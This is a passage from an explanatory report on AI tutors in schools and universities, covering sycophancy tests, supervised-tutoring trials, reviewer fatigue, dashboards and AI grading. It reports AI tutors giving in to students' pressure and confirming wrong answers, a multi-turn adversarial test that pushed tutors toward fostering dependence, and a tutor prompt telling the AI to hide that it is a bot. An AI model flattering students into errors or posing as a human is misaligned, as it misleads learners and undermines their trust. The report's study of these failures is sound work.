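Arvin also found that the smallest model gave the right answer to one question a probability of 64%. When the student asked about a particular wrong answer, the right answer's probability fell to 1% and the wrong answer's rose to 99%.

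This behaviour is partly defensible, because a student's guess is some evidence about the answer, and a model that is unsure could reasonably give it some weight. But the student is asking for an independent check, and agreement adds very little if the tutor relied on the student's guess, much like the agreement of several AI classmates running on one model.

The five models tested are now old. The test was also harder than real tutoring in one way, because the models had to reply with a single letter and could not work the problem out in writing. It was easier in another, because the student made only one remark and never argued. Mishra points out in *The Yes-Bot Problem* that once an AI has agreed with a mistake, the student may build on it, and the AI may then elaborate on what the student has added.

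### Students who push back

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested how AI tutors respond when a student argues with them. In their test, EduFrameTrap, a simulated student states a common misconception from one of six subjects, including physics, economics and biology. The tutor replies, the student presses it to agree, and only the tutor's next reply is scored.

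The table shows how often each of two models gave in. The remarks show how a student might defend the claim that 2(x + 3) equals 2x + 3.

| Kind of pressure | What the student might say | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "My notes say I'm right." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't tell me I'm wrong." | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced ideas | "It's true in arithmetic modulo 3." | 7.7% | 17.9% |

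The last remark is correct but irrelevant to the student's homework, which is about ordinary numbers. Arithmetic modulo 3 uses only the remainder after dividing by 3, so 6 and 3 count as the same number. A model may start explaining this advanced idea and end up endorsing the student's mistake.

Both models gave way about 14% of the time overall, but one did so much more often with upset students and the other with students who used advanced terms out of place. A school that looked only at the overall rate would consider them equally good. How confidently the student spoke had little effect on GPT-5.2.

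The 14% figure is uncertain. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them, and GPT-5.2 found no fault with any of its own. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and classed 10 of those as sycophantic. If the judges missed sycophantic replies at that rate among all the replies they both passed, the true figure would be about 23%. However, Kasneci and Kasneci were also arguing that the problem is serious, and many of the disputed replies mixed reassurance with correction, so another reader might have classed fewer of them as sycophantic.

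Kasneci and Kasneci want developers to treat this as a safety failure and test for it before a tutor reaches a classroom. They discuss several objections. Some people would call it a quality problem and worry that the word "safety" will lose its meaning. A tutor should also sometimes defer to a student's notes, since a teacher may use a particular notation or sign convention. Blunt correction can discourage students, so a softer reply may be good teaching.

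They respond by defining the failure narrowly. A tutor can be warm, cautious or willing to follow the teacher's conventions, and it fails only if it confirms a false claim, or blurs whether it is false, after the student has pressed it to agree. This definition deals well with the worry about discouraging students. Deferring to notes is harder in practice, because the tutor usually can't see them and has to guess whether the student has found a different convention or copied something wrongly.

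EduFrameTrap involved no real students, so it cannot show that they learn less from a tutor that gives in. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. In that study, 24 students new to machine learning repaired faulty programs with two versions of a GPT-4.1 chatbot, one that agreed with their misconceptions and one that corrected them. With the agreeable version, the students gave up fewer of their misconceptions and did significantly worse at the task.

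Yet 71% of them noticed no difference between the two, and they rated both about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Students are therefore unlikely to complain about an agreeable tutor, and satisfaction surveys will not help schools detect one. Correcting people also did not make the chatbot less popular, which is mildly good news for developers. The researchers built the agreeable version to validate mistakes, so an ordinary chatbot would probably do less damage.

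### What SafeTutors measured

Longer conversations may give a tutor more chances to fail. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports that "pedagogical" harm, one of its 11 categories of harm, rose from 17.7% in single replies to 77.8% in dialogues of five to eight turns, on problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. This category consists of encouraging students to trust the AI too much, depend on it or become attached to it. Averaged over all 11 categories, harm rose by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the subject. False or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

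These figures don't measure how often tutors behave this way in everyday use. The researchers generated the dialogues with a technique from security testing, in which the student starts with an ordinary problem and each message pushes the tutor further towards a chosen harm. They also wrote the single questions to be risky, and used GPT-5.2 to filter out those that weren't. The two sets contain different questions, and a tutor has little opportunity to make a student dependent on it in a single reply. The jump to 77.8% therefore shows only that persistent pressure can bring out this behaviour.

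Ten of the 11 models were open models that anyone can download, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Most of them are now well behind the best models. The eleventh was GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model. Its rates in the same category rose even more steeply, from 9–22% in single replies, depending on the subject, to around 90% in the dialogues. Larger models were not reliably safer. The largest version of Qwen2.5 did better than the smallest in 17 of 33 single-reply comparisons and worse in 14.

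Even the models that gave away answers least often did so in about 14 to 16% of their single replies, and one did so in 38% of its chemistry replies. The models were usually clear and mostly stayed on topic, but they almost never challenged the student to think further.

### Hints, first attempts and firm correction

The Turkish trial is the best evidence that limiting a tutor to hints can prevent a loss in learning. It can't show that the hints alone were responsible, because the version of GPT-4 that gave hints also had the teachers' solutions, while the plain version was wrong half the time. The benefit was also modest, since students with a textbook did just as well as those with the hint-giving tutor.

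Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that steered people towards better ways of using the same AI. Four raised scores on later tests by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. In one of the other two, a tutor with built-in guidance did no better than ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores. Most of these comparisons are between two ways of using AI, so students might have learned just as much without it.

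Hints can also go on too long. In the British classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, human tutors often had to step in because the AI kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described the AI asking a child to dig deeper into an answer that was already right, and the child saying, "No, I've got it." Students who lose patience may look for a way around the rules, as students using Khanmigo did after Khan Academy made it much less likely to give away answers.

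The Turkish tutor's prompt sensibly told GPT-4 to begin with as little information as possible and give more if the student still struggled, up to the next step of the solution. But it never allowed the full solution, so a student who could not use the last hint had no further help available. A worked example of a similar problem would help such a student more than another question, and still leave them the original problem to solve.

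The same prompt required GPT-4 to ask students to show their work and say where they were stuck before it gave any help. This makes the student recall something and gives the tutor a particular mistake to respond to. But a student can satisfy the rule with a guess. Hazra and colleagues give the example of a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 who asks, "Is x = 2?" If the tutor replies that x is 5 and shows the working, the student has nothing left to solve. A better reply would ask the student to put 2 into the equation, which gives 11 instead of 20.

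Requiring an attempt also means that the model receives the student's wrong answer before it replies, and the models in Arvin's study became less accurate in that situation. A tutor with this rule therefore needs the correct solution in advance. A teacher can supply it, or the software can have the model solve the problem before it receives the student's work. This will not always be enough, since models in the study of logic proofs still approved wrong steps when they had an expert's solution.

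Kasneci and Kasneci say a tutor's corrections should be "kind-but-correct". *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a Technical University of Munich summary of their work, advises developers to reward such corrections in training, especially when a learner cites an authority or asks for reassurance. There is little evidence yet on how such corrections affect learning. The 24 students in Bo and colleagues' study did better with a chatbot that corrected them, but none of these studies tested the approach with school pupils.

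A tutor can correct a mistake firmly without giving the answer away. Suppose the student with 2(x + 3) = 10 insists on 3.5 because that is the answer in their notes, and asks the tutor not to call it wrong. The tutor can say that many people make mistakes with brackets and that the notes may be about a different equation. It should still say clearly that 3.5 is not the solution and ask the student to check it in the equation, leaving them to find the correct number.

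## Human review of an AI tutor's messages

An AI tutor prompted to correct students kindly and to stop asking questions in time will sometimes fail to do so. One safeguard is supervised tutoring, in which a person reviews each AI message before the student sees it.

Suppose a student works out that x = 2 in 2(x + 3) = 10 and types "got it, can I go now?" The software gives the model the question, the student's earlier wrong answer and the conversation so far. The model drafts a reply: "Well done! Can you explain why the 3 gets multiplied too?" Only a human tutor sees this draft. The tutor can approve it, edit it or replace it, perhaps with "Well done! Back to your lesson," before sending a reply to the student.

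### A trial in five British schools

The British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* tested this arrangement over seven weeks in May and June 2025. It involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools, and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers. Google's LearnLM team ran it with Eedi, whose online maths platform the schools already used.

Lessons on the platform consist of short units of multiple-choice questions. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a written hint and 74 to chat with a tutor when they got the first question in a unit wrong. For each chat, the software chose at random whether the tutor wrote the messages alone or supervised LearnLM. Supervising tutors had to revise every draft until they would have been happy to send it as their own.

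| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The bottom row is the most informative because it shows how students did on a new topic before getting any help with it. Students did 5.5 percentage points better after supervised LearnLM than after a human tutor, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +12.4. The researchers put the probability of a real advantage at 93.6%, which is encouraging, but there could still be no difference or a small loss. The advantage over written hints is much more certain, at 10.1 points (4.6 to 15.4).

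Students reached the next unit on the same day, so the trial does not measure what they remembered a month later. They also moved between the two kinds of tutoring, so the trial cannot show the effect of a full term of just one kind. Three of the five tutors the researchers interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's way of teaching. If they used what they learned when tutoring alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage. But Google and Eedi both had an interest in a good result, and no independent team has repeated the trial yet.

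### What the tutors changed

The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged and edited or replaced the other 926. In 2% of all drafts, they changed only one or two characters, nearly always to delete or swap an emoji, so 76.4% of drafts had minimal or no edits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first sorted the edits by apparent purpose, and researchers and tutors then checked the results.

| Purpose of the edit | Share of the 926 edits | Example |
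|---|---|---|
| Pace | 44.3% | LearnLM asked a student with the right answer to explain it. The tutor supplied an explanation. |
| Factual or contextual clarity | 33.6% | LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph. The tutor asked how many students were in the class. |
| Tone | 19.5% | "Okay" became "Great". |

Almost two thirds of the edits therefore changed the pace or tone. The clarity edits were rarely corrections of fact, since only five of the 926 edited drafts contained a factual error. In the example above, the tutor replaced a vague question with a plainer one. The tutors mostly contributed their judgment of the student, such as whether a child had had enough or needed encouragement. They also had information that LearnLM lacked. For instance, LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions, so it could not greet a student as someone it had already helped twice.

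The count of five errors may be too low. It comes from a review of the edited drafts after the trial, so it would not include any error that a tutor approved without noticing. If 1% of the 2,691 unchanged drafts had contained such an error, 27 wrong messages would have reached students. The review also found no harmful content, and tutors are less likely to have overlooked any, since a harmful message is easier to spot than a wrong number.

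### Why the trial says little about unsupervised tutoring

No student in the trial used LearnLM without a tutor checking its messages. Students experience whole conversations rather than separate drafts, so the 76.4% figure doesn't mean the AI could have managed about three quarters of the work alone. A typical session had about eight turns. If each session had eight drafts and every draft had the same independent 25.6% chance of an edit, only about 9% of sessions would have had no edits (0.744⁸). The true share was probably higher, because edits tend to cluster in difficult sessions, but those are the sessions where a tutor matters most.

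A human tutor's edit also changes the rest of the conversation. When the tutor lets a bored student go, for example, the session ends. Without the edit, LearnLM might have asked another question, and the student might have guessed, become rude or given up, but nobody knows how LearnLM would have handled that.

The model was also old by 2026 standards. Google built this version of LearnLM from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a current model might need fewer edits. To find out what the reviewers add, a study would need a third group of students who used the same model without reviewers, while someone watched for harm.

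Supervision also affected how honest the tutoring was. The researchers had told students beforehand that tutors might use AI, but students could not see which messages came from LearnLM. LearnLM's prompt instructed it not to reveal that it was a bot, and included a sample reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. That claim was roughly true while a tutor approved every message. If a school used the same prompt without a tutor, the claim would be false, and students might trust the AI as they would a teacher.

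### An AI that advises the tutor

In the reverse arrangement, a person writes to the student and the AI makes suggestions. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Tutor CoPilot* with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in the southern United States. The students were behind in mathematics and received tutoring by online chat at school from a company called FEV Tutor.

A tutor who wanted help pressed a button. The software replaced names with placeholders and sent GPT-4 up to ten recent messages, the lesson topic, and instructions based on how experienced teachers respond to mistakes. It then offered three replies, each using a different approach, such as giving a hint or asking a simpler question. The tutor could edit a reply, request another or ignore them all.

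From March to May 2024, 388 randomly chosen tutors had the tool and 395 did not. Pupils whose tutor had it passed the short test at the end of a session 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. The gain was largest for pupils whose tutors the company had rated lowest (65% compared with 56%). Tutors with the tool were more likely to ask pupils to explain their thinking and less likely to give generic praise.

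Tutors used the tool in only about 29% of the sessions where they had it. If the tool made no difference in the other sessions, the average gain of 4 points implies a gain of about 14 points in the sessions where they used it (4 divided by 0.29). Wang and colleagues estimate the same figure. But the assumption may not hold, because tutors with the tool also had extra training, which may have helped a little even when they didn't use the tool.

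The study found no significant effect on the end-of-year mathematics test. It had little chance of finding one, because pupils switched between tutors with and without the tool over only about seven weeks. Wang and colleagues estimate that using the tool for a full year would raise scores by 0.024 SD, and that confirming an effect that small would take about 16,000 students. One of the researchers also worked part-time for FEV Tutor to build the tool into its platform.

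A distracted supervising tutor may approve a bad draft with one click, whereas Tutor CoPilot sends nothing to the pupil if the tutor is distracted. A tutor using Tutor CoPilot can still copy a bad suggestion, but has to request it first. However, pupils don't benefit from the AI when their tutor doesn't think to ask for a suggestion, and the tutor still has to write most of the messages. Some tutors also found the suggestions "too smart" and had to simplify them for the pupils.

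### Review after the student has read the answer

Staff in a large university course can rarely read every AI answer before a student needs it. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a first-year calculus course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, where an AI model answers students' questions on the course forum almost at once. Each answer is labelled as the model's, and the instructor endorses, edits, comments on or deletes it within 24 hours.

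The researchers had trained a small open model on past questions and answers from the course. In a test on 150 questions before the course began, five instructors rated 75.3% of its answers fully correct and another 12% mostly correct. In autumn 2025, 154 students asked 569 questions, and the instructor handled the answers as follows.

| Instructor's action | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Endorsed unchanged | 26.3% |
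| Edited | 1.4% |
| Kept, with a comment added | 27.6% |
| Deleted | 44.7% |

The instructor said that most of the deleted answers were correct but unsuitable, for example because they were too complicated or addressed a different question from the one the student meant. In the British trial, too, the problem was usually not a factual error. Editing was rare because it often took more effort than adding a comment.

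The calculus model's much higher rejection rate does not mean it was that much worse than LearnLM. LearnLM wrote one line at a time and already had the student's mistake and an explanation of it, whereas the calculus model had to work out what a student meant and write a full answer. The instructor was also judging whether each answer should stay on a forum the whole class could read.

The main weakness of human review is delay. The instructor deleted roughly 250 answers, assuming each question had one answer, and students could have read and used any answer before it was deleted. Questions rose sharply before homework and quiz deadlines, when students had the least time to wait for a correction. The instructors who tested the model also warned that its errors tended to be subtle, so students working alone might miss them.

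In a survey of 105 students who had used the forum, 39% said they trusted the model enough not to check every answer, while about 31% disagreed. Many of those who left comments liked getting a quick answer and then the instructor's confirmation. This process works best if students treat the answer as provisional until the instructor has reviewed it. A "not yet reviewed" label would help. When the instructor deletes an answer, the software should notify the student who asked and include a reason if possible.

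### Teachers who lead the lesson

Teachers can also guide students' use of an AI without checking its messages. They choose the task, decide how long students spend on it and discuss the results, while the students talk to the AI directly.

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a programme of this kind in Nigeria for the World Bank. For six weeks, first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, in teacher-guided English sessions after school. The study found a gain of 0.31 SD on the trial's overall assessment. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the analysis for the World Bank by rerunning the code, and they reproduced every result.

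That check makes a calculation error unlikely, but it cannot separate the chatbot's effect from that of the teacher or the extra study time. Students in the programme had extra English sessions after school, and some of the gain may have come from those hours. A fairer test would give another group the same sessions and teachers without the chatbot.

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports on a trial in Sierra Leone that kept lesson time the same. The trial included 1,763 students in grades 7 and 8 at 12 schools. The researchers randomly chose 24 of the 48 mathematics classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their lessons for eight weeks. The feature is meant to teach rather than hand over answers. Teachers in both groups had the same training.

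In a lesson with Gemini, the teacher introduced the goals, pairs of students worked through the material with Gemini on a shared device, the class discussed it, and the teacher summed up. During the discussion, the teacher can catch Gemini's mistakes and students' misunderstandings, but only after the students have seen Gemini's messages. Two students sharing a screen may also catch errors that either would miss alone.

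Classes with Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95% interval of 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or very large. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests, which gives some protection against bias from Google's interest in the result. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 students at the final test and 1,423 with results from both tests, and records no link between dropping out and using Gemini.

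Students with higher first test scores benefited more, by 0.195 SD for each additional standard deviation in that score. If the average student gained about 0.26 SD, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 SD, and one who started one standard deviation above would have gained about 0.45 SD. By contrast, with Tutor CoPilot, pupils of the weakest tutors gained most, although that study compared tutors rather than students. *Teaching with Gemini* suggests motivation, reading ability and experience with computers as likely obstacles for weaker students.

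BusinessDay reported that the Nigerian students had made 1.5 to 2 years of progress in six weeks, and the Sierra Leone report claims 1.2 to 1.7 years. Both figures convert the effects into years of schooling by assuming that students in such countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.21 SD in a year (0.31 divided by 2 or 1.5, for example). The same effects would equal far less time in a school system where students usually learn faster, so it would be a mistake to read them as two years of lessons completed in two months.

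These trials show that students can gain from an AI even when nobody approves its messages, at least while a teacher leads the lesson. They do not show how much of the gain depends on the teacher. They also measured average test scores, so they cannot rule out that some students learned false things from the AI.

### AI tutors with nobody checking

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that review may be unnecessary. In the study, 2,383 adults, mostly aged 18 to 23, prepared for the GRE in summer 2026. Many universities use this test to select graduate students. After a practice test, participants spent an hour with an AI tutor, with an expert human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. They then took another test without help. The 13 AI tutors had only brief instructions, planned their own lessons and wrote their own practice problems,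 and nobody reviewed their messages.

Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 percentage points less than students with human tutors, with a 90% interval for the difference from −2.18 to +1.03. The researchers had decided to call the two equivalent if the whole interval lay within 4.09 points of zero, and it did. Students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 points more than those who watched videos. AI and human tutoring were also equivalent for the mathematics section alone. The researchers could not establish equivalence for the verbal section, where the average gain was higher with human tutors than with any of the AI tutors.

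The study had no comparison group that only did practice questions for an hour, so some of the gain may come from the practice rather than from the AI. It tested people straight after the tutoring and did not measure how much they remembered later. Handshake AI, whose parent platform supplied the participants, funded the study.

Even so, if unsupervised AI tutors can match experts at teaching GRE material, current models can probably explain most school mathematics well enough. The case for reviewing a tutor's messages then depends less on how well it can explain the subject than on how it responds when a student is bored, upset, mistaken or trying to avoid the work.

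*StudentBench* provides little evidence about such students. Its participants were adults who had signed up for a paid study, and the researchers excluded sessions with signs of low effort, such as very rapid answers or frequent switching between browser tabs. Those exclusions make sense for measuring what a tutor can teach someone who is trying, but school tutors routinely work with children who stop trying. In the British trial, the most common edit was to adjust the pace before students lost patience.

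Adults are also better able than children to notice when they have not understood an explanation and to ask for another. In the German programming lessons, children often just said "yes" to the tutor. A similar experiment with 12-year-olds could compare supervised and unsupervised versions of the same AI tutor, keep the data from sessions in which students lost interest, and test everyone again some weeks later. Until someone runs that experiment, the adult result is a good reason to test unsupervised tutors with children, but not to assume they are safe.

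### The cost of a reviewer

Human tutors account for nearly all the cost of supervised tutoring. After the British trial, the researchers ran a small simulation in which six tutors worked while six others played students. New students arrived every minute until the tutor could no longer cope.

| | Human tutor alone | Supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
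| Sessions at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Supervising LearnLM took tutors longer per session, but they could handle more sessions at once, so the cost fell by about 14%, to £0.861. LearnLM accounted for only £0.0037 of that. Schools and companies have a strong reason to remove the human tutor, because doing so would save more than 99% of the remaining cost. In *StudentBench*, the cheapest AI tutor cost about seven cents for the whole session, while the researchers priced an hour with a human tutor at $75.

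Advice to tutors is cheaper to add because the school is already paying the tutors. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* puts the model costs of Tutor CoPilot at $1,419.66 for 388 tutors over two months, or about $20 per tutor a year. The advice does not make the human tutoring itself cheaper. FEV Tutor, which provided the tutors, was no longer operating by January 2025.

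The supply of human tutors is also limited. Eedi has about 25, and its researcher Bibi Groot told KRDO that giving students broader access to them would take "an army of tutors". Groot suggests letting the AI handle most conversations and bringing in a person when a student derails one or has a misconception that the AI cannot resolve. This would be far cheaper, but it relies on the software to detect when a person is needed. Rudeness is easy to detect, but students who happily accept a wrong explanation give no sign that they need help.

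### Waiting for approval

Review also takes time. In an early pilot of Tutor CoPilot, suggestions took more than 30 seconds to appear, which frustrated tutors until the developers fixed it. With supervised tutoring, the student has to wait for the model to write a draft and then for a tutor to review it, and the tutor may be busy with two or three other students. The British researchers did not report how long students waited. Their supervised sessions were longer, but LearnLM's extra questions could account for some of that.

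In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, the average reply time of the AI tutors ranged from about 2 to 31 seconds. In mathematics sessions, students with faster tutors wrote more messages, students who wrote more got more practice problems right, and those students gained more on the test. This pattern did not appear in verbal sessions, and it does not prove that speed caused the gains. But it suggests that students could learn somewhat less if a careful review makes them wait too long.

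### Reviewers who approve without reading

Reviewers can protect students only if they read the drafts, and the simulation suggests they have little time to do so. If its sessions had about eight drafts each, like those in the trial, a tutor handling 41 sessions an hour would review about 330 drafts, with 11 seconds for each. That is enough time to read one line, but not always enough to check a calculation and recall the student's earlier mistakes.

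None of these trials measured how often reviewers approved a message without reading it. The British trial is mildly reassuring, because tutors edited a quarter of the drafts and corrected all five errors that the later review found. The calculus instructor deleted almost half of the answers, so he or she was certainly not approving them automatically. But the tutors and the instructor were taking part in research, over a few weeks or months, and knew that others would study their decisions.

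Better models could make the reviewer's job harder. At the error rate in the British trial, a tutor reviewing 330 drafts an hour would see a known factual error only about once every two hours. Many drafts needed a change of pace or tone, which gave the tutors a reason to keep reading. If only one in 100 of a newer model's drafts needed an edit, reviewers would have much less to keep them alert and could easily start clicking "approve" out of habit. The tutors also became more comfortable with AI, rating themselves 3.4 out of 5 at the start of the trial and 3.9 at the end. They may have learned what LearnLM did well, or they may have begun to trust it too much.

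A school can test its reviewers by occasionally planting a draft with a deliberate error among the tutor's real ones. If they catch 45 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is probably between about 78% and 97%. Some planted drafts should contain false statements, and others should approve a student's wrong answer, which a reviewer who is skimming may see only as friendly encouragement. The software must block every planted draft that a reviewer approves, so that none reaches a student.

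## What teachers do in the classroom and what the rules require

Thirty students using an AI tutor at once can send dozens of messages a minute, far more than one teacher could review. In most classrooms, teachers therefore oversee the AI by deciding when and for what students may use it, watching the class while they use it, reading some of the conversations later, discussing the AI's mistakes and deciding the final grades.

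*AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of these practices. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, 21 teachers in Washington State used a platform called Colleague AI Classroom with more than 600 students in grades 6 to 12. As this was a codesign study, the teachers also helped to improve the platform while they used it. The researchers drew their findings from the teachers' reports and the platform's records, and did not observe lessons or test what students learned. The teachers were paid volunteers, and four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the platform.

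### Choosing the moment and setting the task

Li suggests keeping error-prone chatbots away from students until they know the basics of a concept. The teachers in Washington sometimes had students explore a topic with the AI first, for example to prepare for a seminar. Both approaches could be sensible, because someone in a seminar may object to a student's false claim, while a student who learns a false rule in statistics starts using it right away.

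A tutor can help students revise a topic they have already studied. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor for science exams, with 929 students in Years 9 and 10 (about 13 to 15 years old) in England. For half an hour a week over four weeks, some students used Medly while others revised the same topic with any other resources they liked. The Medly group scored 2.56 marks higher on a 35-mark test, or 0.33 SD. However, 31% of the students never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the control group. Nobody used Medly before the topic was taught in class, so the trial is consistent with Li's advice but doesn't test it.

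Choosing the moment takes a teacher almost no effort, but setting the task takes more. On the Washington platform, the teacher wrote instructions for the AI on what to discuss and how, and could test the conversation as a student before the lesson. Every student saw the same opening message, and the AI then adapted the conversation to their replies. For the bracket problem, a teacher might write, "Ask the student to expand 2(x + 3) and test the result with x = 1. Stop when they have put the rule in their own words."

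Liu and colleagues studied 114 conversations with AI that 18 teachers set up for their students. They found that conversations without a clear goal drifted or overwhelmed younger students, and that tasks worked better when they ended in something visible, such as a notebook entry. About 28% of the teachers reported that most students took part thoughtfully, 66% reported mixed engagement and 6% reported little. Students were more likely to treat the AI as entertainment when the teacher was less involved, so teachers had to stay involved even when the task was well written.

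The researchers asked teachers to spend 5 to 10 hours a week on the study, including meetings and lessons. A teacher who already knew the software would need less time, but 15 minutes of preparation for each conversation still adds up over a year.

Teachers may also need to explain why the AI behaves as it does. In *A Theory-Guided LLM Pedagogical Agent Supporting Open-Ended STEM+C Learning*, Cohn, Rayala and colleagues (2026) gave 11 pairs of high-school students an AI peer that ran on GPT-5 and helped them build computer models of motion. It asked questions and gave hints instead of answers. Students valued the questions but were often frustrated at not getting answers. Cohn and colleagues recommend introducing such an agent properly and having the teacher explain its role. They did not compare classes with and without an explanation, so it is unclear how much this would help.

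### Watching the class live

A live dashboard shows teachers which students are stuck in time to help them. Teachers in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) wanted to know who was ahead, who was struggling and which step of a worksheet each student had reached. But they worried about monitoring students too closely and having too much information to take in.

*ClassAid* (2026) describes a dashboard for programming lessons that shows the teacher a card for each student. The dashboard alerts the teacher when a student marks the AI's feedback as unhelpful three times in one task. The teacher can then open that student's conversation, or change how the AI supports one student or the whole class.

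The best controlled evidence comes from Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that puts the dashboard in the teacher's field of view. Holstein and Aleven, in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (2022), explain that teachers learn a lot from students' faces and posture, and wanted a tool that let them keep looking at the class. A teacher wearing Lumilo sees symbols floating above students' heads. A red question mark means a student probably won't master a skill without more help than the software can give. The Hechinger Report describes a "Zzz" that appears after two minutes without work, and an alert for students who click through hints without thinking. The teacher can also select a student to see examples of their recent errors.

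The experiment involved 343 middle-school students in 18 classes, with eight teachers at four schools. Students took a test, practised linear equations for two lessons with an intelligent tutoring system called Lynnette, and took another test. The researchers randomly assigned each class to one of three conditions:

- The teacher walked around as usual, without glasses.
- The teacher wore glasses that could show a student's screen from a distance but gave no alerts or analysis.
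- The teacher wore the full version of Lumilo.

The results cover the 286 students who attended every session. They learned most when the teacher had the full version, whose alerts and analysis helped students learn more than the simpler glasses alone did. Teachers with the full version spent much more of their time with students who had scored low on the first test. Those students improved more than similar students in the other two conditions, while high scorers did about the same in all three.

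But more than half of the gain appeared even when teachers wore the simpler glasses, according to The Hechinger Report. Tes' *‘Smart’ glasses for teachers help pupils learn* reports that students were also less likely to game the software when the teacher wore them. They apparently worked harder because they thought the teacher was watching. Holstein suspects this part of the benefit would fade as students got used to the glasses.

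Teachers with Lumilo spent an average of about 24 seconds per visit to a student, often just asking what to do next or offering encouragement. In a pilot lesson, an alert suggested that a seventh-grader was off task. The teacher knew this was out of character, asked how the student was feeling, and learned that the student's partner had just broken up with them. The teacher let the student take the day off from maths.

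A dashboard for a language-model tutor may not work as well. Lynnette checks equations against rules, so it can recognise 2x + 3 = 10 as a wrong step and count it. If a language model misses the mistake, the dashboard won't show it, and the student will seem to be doing fine. The Scratch tutor in Germany missed most of the children's errors, so alerts based on its judgments would have left out many of those who most needed help.

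The experiment was also short, had only about six classes in each condition, and tested the researchers' own invention. IES's *Effects of Mixed-Reality, Real-Time Analytics Teacher Tools on Teachers and Student Learning* (2024) lists a grant of almost $2 million for a follow-up project to develop and pilot Lumilo 2. The grant runs until June 2027.

Schools may be able to use an ordinary dashboard instead of special glasses. *Following the Impact Chain of the LA Cockpit* analysed 355 messages that teachers sent to students through such a dashboard, and concluded that it helps teachers find students in difficulty. The main drawback of any dashboard is that it needs the teacher's attention. Maier, in *How To Use Teacher Dashboards To Support Learning*, notes cases where teachers largely ignored the information.

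### Reading the conversations afterwards

Reading every student's AI conversation after a lesson is rarely practical. At three minutes each, 30 conversations would take an hour and a half to read. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) therefore proposes showing teachers a short summary of each session by default instead of the full text.

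Colleague AI Classroom offered both, along with lists of the questions students asked most often. Teachers found these lists the most useful part, because they could see at a glance what to reteach. They also rated more than 140 summaries of individual conversations. About 90% were easy to understand, but only about two thirds were fully accurate, and half needed no changes.

When curious students tested the AI to see what it could do, the software tended to wrongly report that they were less engaged and needed extra support. A teacher who knew them would probably recognise the mistake, but a substitute teacher might not.

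A summary can also match the conversation without revealing that the tutor made an error. The teachers judged whether each summary matched the conversation, not whether the tutor was right. If a tutor wrongly agrees that x = 3.5, a faithful summary could still say that the student solved the equation and felt more confident. Teachers should therefore read a few full conversations as well. If one conversation in ten contains a tutor error, a random sample of ten has about a 65% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and takes half an hour to read at three minutes per conversation. If only one in 50 has an error, the chance falls to about 18%, so a school with a fairly accurate tutor would do better to combine samples from several classes.

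### Discussing errors and deciding grades

If a teacher spots a wrong answer from the AI in a student's log, they can show it to the class in the next lesson without the student's name. The teacher asks what is wrong with it, then corrects it, since other students may have read something similar. This takes perhaps ten minutes. Some evidence supports longer lessons on finding an AI's errors, but brief discussions like this are largely untested.

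The AI's grading gave the students in Washington their own reason to doubt it. Nineteen teachers used the platform for 58 assignments, and in the median class the AI graded 92% of the work handed in. Teachers could change the marking criteria beforehand and the grade afterwards. They complained that the AI sometimes used different point scales for different students, or took off points for things the task had not asked for. Many ignored or adjusted the scores but kept the written comments as a first draft. Fifty-seven percent of teachers found the comments useful, while 18% found them incorrect or misleading.

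Students questioned grades too, especially when a low score contradicted a positive comment. They had good reason to object, since their teachers also found the scores inconsistent. Liu and colleagues report that teachers restored students' trust in the assessment by explaining or rewording the feedback.

Restoring students' confidence in a grade is good only if the grade is fair. A teacher who justifies an unfair score makes students trust it more without correcting it. It is better to check the score against the criteria first, then correct it or show the student why it is right. The study relied on teachers' accounts and did not measure students' trust before and after these conversations, so it can't show how often teachers raised trust in unfair scores.

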